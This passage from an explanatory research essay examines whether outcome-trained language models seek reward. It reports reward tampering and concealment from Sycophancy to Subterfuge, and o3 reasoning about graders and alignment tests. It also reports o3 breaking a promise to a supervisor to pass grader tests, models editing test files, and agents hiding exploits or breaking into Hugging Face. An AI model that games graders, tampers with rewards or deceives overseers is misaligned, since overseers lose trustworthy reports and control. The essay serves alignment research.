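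Suppose p = 0.001, S = 0.7 and L = 0.5, and that all three scores are equally easy to train. They start to grow at these rates:

- Tendency to seek reward: p(1 − p)(S − L) = 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0002
- Reward-seeking skill: pS(1 − S) = 0.001 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0002
- Local skill: (1 − p)L(1 − L) = 0.999 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

Reward-seeking works better at first, but the model rarely uses it. The local skill improves more than a thousand times faster and catches up after about 3.6 units of training time, when p is still about 0.1%, so reward-seeking has no advantage from then on.

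Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 such environments at once, and that reward-seeking transfers completely between them while local skills don't transfer at all. Each environment then adds its 0.0002, so the tendency to seek reward starts to grow at about 0.2, close to the rate for local skill. Whether this is enough depends on what transfers:

| What transfers between the 1,000 environments | Initial growth of the tendency | Result |
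|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0002 | Reward-seeking stays at about 0.1% of attempts |
| The tendency to seek reward, but not the skill | 0.2 | It peaks at about 0.15%, then declines |
| Both the tendency and the skill | 0.2 | It takes over after about 6 units of training time |

Reward-seeking keeps improving and stays ahead if both the tendency and the skill transfer, but if only the tendency transfers, local skill still catches up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its starting probability is smaller. *Physics of RL* found that this relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Simulations with more varied environments gave a similar result, as long as reward-seeking had a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

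The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking.
- In each environment, a single number describes the tendency to seek reward, and one more describes each skill.
- Both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward.
- Getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't improve the other.
- Gains that transfer from different environments simply add up.
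- The model trains on all the environments at once.
- Thinking about the grader has no cost.

A model that reasons about its grader still has to write the code or prove the theorem, so it would probably benefit from local skills too. If so, training would be more likely to strengthen reward-seeking. However, a commenter pointed out that if reward-seeking relies on local skills in every environment, learning to seek reward may not be worth the extra effort.

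The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers between many tasks, though it isn't reward-seeking. This points to a more serious limitation of the toy model, which treats everything other than reward-seeking as local. A general aim of doing what the user asked could transfer just as well, and may be much more common when training begins. In that case, task variety alone would not favour reward-seeking, which would need some other advantage, such as graders that often reward answers the user wouldn't want.

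*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on language models that researchers have trained to have a known starting tendency and a known difference in skill. The researchers could then train these language models on a few environments and measure how far the tendency and the skills spread to other environments.

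## Do language models trained on outcomes act on beliefs about what is rewarded?

A toy model can show when training would favour reward-seeking, but finding out whether it has done so requires experiments on trained language models. One direct test is to give a model the chance to change its own reward. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), after training a version of Claude on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards.

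The series began with mild exploits. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by overpraising bad poetry. In harder tasks, it could earn reward by altering a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The final test gave it access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the program that calculated its reward. The researchers had never rewarded it for editing that program.

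The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these, it also edited the tests that would have revealed the change. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 is therefore too low for all reward tampering and closer to the number of concealed cases. A model that hadn't trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 times expected at the trained model's rate.

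Training on milder exploits therefore made tampering more likely. But the model did not tamper with its reward in more than 99.8% of trials, so it was far from a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. It could still have cared about reward, because it may rarely have thought of editing the program. To detect reward-seeking that stops short of tampering, researchers need evidence about how a model chooses its answers.

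### What o3 wrote about its graders

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is one source of such evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve the abilities of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario. For instance, a model fixing a program might reason about which hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

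Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often o3 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In such tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over training, although o3 hadn't trained on tests of this kind. On difficult engineering tasks, the rate stayed at zero. They also used an automated monitor to look for metagaming of any kind, and this increased on both sets of tasks. o3 also searched its files for a grader more often.

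Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In one test, where the model has to record readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. When the researchers told it that scoring above a certain threshold on a quiz would prevent its deployment, this reasoning increased considerably during training. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment.

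Safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and o3's release, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples, in a test with an impossible coding task. In the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test with the falsified readings, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether o3 had started reporting honestly for good reasons in that last test or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

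### Why the reasoning does not reveal a motive

A model that mentions its grader doesn't necessarily act to please it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one test, o3 could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers. Its reasoning about oversight in this test increased during training, but its rate of misaligned behaviour ended close to where it had started.

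The reasoning is also hard to interpret. In one example, o3 considered using code against its instructions, reasoned that somebody might notice, and decided to obey. It may have obeyed for fear of a penalty, but a model that had already decided to obey might write the same thing while looking for further reasons to obey. In other examples, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, or referred to the same process as both training and evaluation. It also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. OpenAI reports that o3's reasons for misbehaving were not directly interpretable from what it wrote.

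A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning the belief. To test whether the belief matters, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Changing the belief

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to do this. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, included both researchers who had studied metagaming.

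They changed the beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if some false claim were true. This is called synthetic document finetuning. The claims concerned three choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct:

- building a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension, or with a loop
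- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

In the researchers' first attempts, the documents described only one authority's preferences, and the results were misleading. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and started using them. Similarly, a model motivated to please users might adopt a grader's preferred style because it assumed that users liked it too.

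They therefore trained two copies of the model on documents in which the authorities disagree. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, divided equally between the two authorities. The documents describe what each authority wants but never show an AI model complying, so the model can't imitate an example.

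Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If f is a style, G the grader and D the other authority, the grader gap is

gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D opposes it − rate of f when D prefers f and G opposes it

Suppose a model uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs when the grader prefers them, and in 40% when the leadership does. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always used list comprehensions out of habit would have a gap of zero.

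For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], before subtracting, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4.

The gap measures the difference between the grader's influence and the other authority's, not the grader's influence alone. Suppose a belief about the grader shifts the log-odds by g towards whatever the grader prefers, and a belief about the other authority shifts them by d towards whatever that authority prefers. The log-odds are then b + g − d for the first copy and b − g + d for the second, where b is the model's ordinary tendency to use the style. The gap is 2(g − d), so a model strongly and equally influenced by both authorities could score zero.

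### A growing gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in o3's capabilities training. They tested all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each pairing had three styles and two versions of the disagreement, so they finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. They averaged the results over 14 kinds of coding task.

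The gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader, with an estimated probability of almost 100%. In the pairings without the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. If training had made o3 more responsive to every authority it read about, those gaps would probably have changed more.

The increase was large on short Python problems, but on a task that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%. These probabilities account for the limited number of programs sampled but not for variation between finetuning runs, since each setting used a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of their procedure, the rates varied by four to six percentage points.

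### Keeping a promise

Coding style has little to do with safety, so the researchers also tested whether o3's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

The model then had to write a program using an editing tool that required a supervisor's permission. To get permission, it had to promise never to use the tool. It could therefore finish the task only by breaking its promise. This table shows how often it did so:

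| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded a broken promise as a failure even if the task succeeded. After reasoning that the grader would run unit tests, which an honest answer would fail, it made the promise and broke it.

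However, the late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its promise even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The test with the falsified readings had a similar pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

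### Models with known aims

No one knows in advance what o3 is trying to do, so Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose aims they had some reason to know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the favoured authority in all three. For example, when the grader was compared with users, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

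The method did less well with the copy trained to please users. On the other three kinds of task, that copy leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that this copy had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the others. The gap was still further towards users than in the original model. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at determining which authority it favours most.

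A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning to pass coding tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For list comprehensions on short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was:

| Model | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
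| Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between the two increases.

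### Other explanations for the increase

The late o3 checkpoint might have followed the grader more often simply because it thought about the documents more often. It did mention them more, even when its reasoning was the same length. The researchers repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap still grew in every pairing with the grader, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this test excluded almost all of the early checkpoint's samples on the ten tasks with an ethical conflict, so its result rests on much less evidence.

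The documents about the grader may also have been easier to believe. An automated grader could plausibly check coding style, but it would be odd for a company's executives to issue a policy on quotation marks. This difference could have grown if o3 learned during training what graders are like. When the researchers asked the checkpoints how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about all four authorities. The researchers consider this weak evidence because a model's rating may not reflect how deeply it has absorbed a claim.

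Another possibility is that the other three authorities lost influence while the grader's stayed the same. Under the formula 2(g − d), this would also widen the gaps involving the grader and leave the rest unchanged. But o3 hardly ever mentioned the fictional EU law at any checkpoint, so the law probably had little influence to lose, which makes this explanation less likely.

A model might also follow the grader's preferences in order to write good code. One of the invented documents claimed that graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python, and a conscientious programmer could take that as advice about quality. Højmark and colleagues would like to make the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, which would help to test this explanation, but they haven't yet done so. The explanation fits the broken promises less well, because deceiving a supervisor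 doesn't make a program better.

The strongest reason for caution is that a simpler version of the experiment, which stated the authorities' conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of finetuning the model on them, didn't show the same increase. Both the early and late checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one didn't consistently favor it more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and the leadership was 50 points at the early checkpoint and 48 at the late one. When they were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five further tests of other kinds also showed no consistent order between the checkpoints.

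Højmark and colleagues think the prompt version fails because capable models recognise it as a test. Some of o3's reasoning supports this, and so does the late checkpoint's weaker ability to follow instructions in prompts generally. But they distrust the prompt results partly because those results contradict the increase they expected, so the evidence for that increase depends heavily on the finetuning method. That evidence also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

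### What a revaluation test adds

The experiment is a revaluation test, like the one in which Adams and Dickinson made rats averse to a food. The authority that opposes the grader is a control, like the free food in the rat experiment. Both copies of the model read equally often about list comprehensions and loops, so neither style should benefit just from being mentioned.

Unlike the LoCA test, the experiment changes only what the model believes about reward. The model receives no reward during finetuning, so it can't learn a new habit from rewards for a particular style. The late o3 checkpoint's choice of style must therefore depend partly on what it had learned about the grader. If OpenAI trained o3 with a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, then model-free credit assignment produced a system whose behaviour depends on an explicit belief about reward.

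However, finetuning changes a model's weights and could alter more than the intended belief. The conclusions about o3 come from altered copies of it, whereas a rat that has fallen ill is still the same animal. The researchers didn't compare the copies with the originals across a wide range of unrelated tasks. They searched about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake, and found only one sample in which a model considered this possibility. A more capable model might notice more often, or might not state its suspicion.

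The test also can't show whether a model seeks reward as an end or as a means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, defines reward-seeking to include both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence. Both would keep or break the promise depending on what they thought the grader rewarded. o3 also didn't try to alter the reward signal in these tests, so the results don't meet Turner's conditions for conceding that he was wrong.

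### Released models and other developers

The o3 checkpoints predate safety training, and the researchers didn't apply the finetuning method to the version that OpenAI released. Other released models provide some evidence. Before Redwood trained it to exploit tests, gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour. In the prompt version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly sided with the grader when the preferences were in the developer's instructions. When they were in the user's message, the gap was only 17 points between the grader and users, and 5 between the grader and the leadership.

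Reasoning about graders seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the replies it sampled from ChatGPT and in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

In tests on longer tasks, agents have behaved in ways aimed at the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to uncover a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly because they wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

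Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders inside its models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report released with the model and cited by Højmark and colleagues, describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activations. The monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represents environments differently according to how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training.

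Anthropic also altered Fable 5's activations to suppress its representation of a grader, which changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training environments. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's detections because it shows that the representation influences the model's actions. But most of the changes were in style and presentation, and Anthropic found no large increase in bad behaviour. It also found that the representations were less active in deployment than in training.
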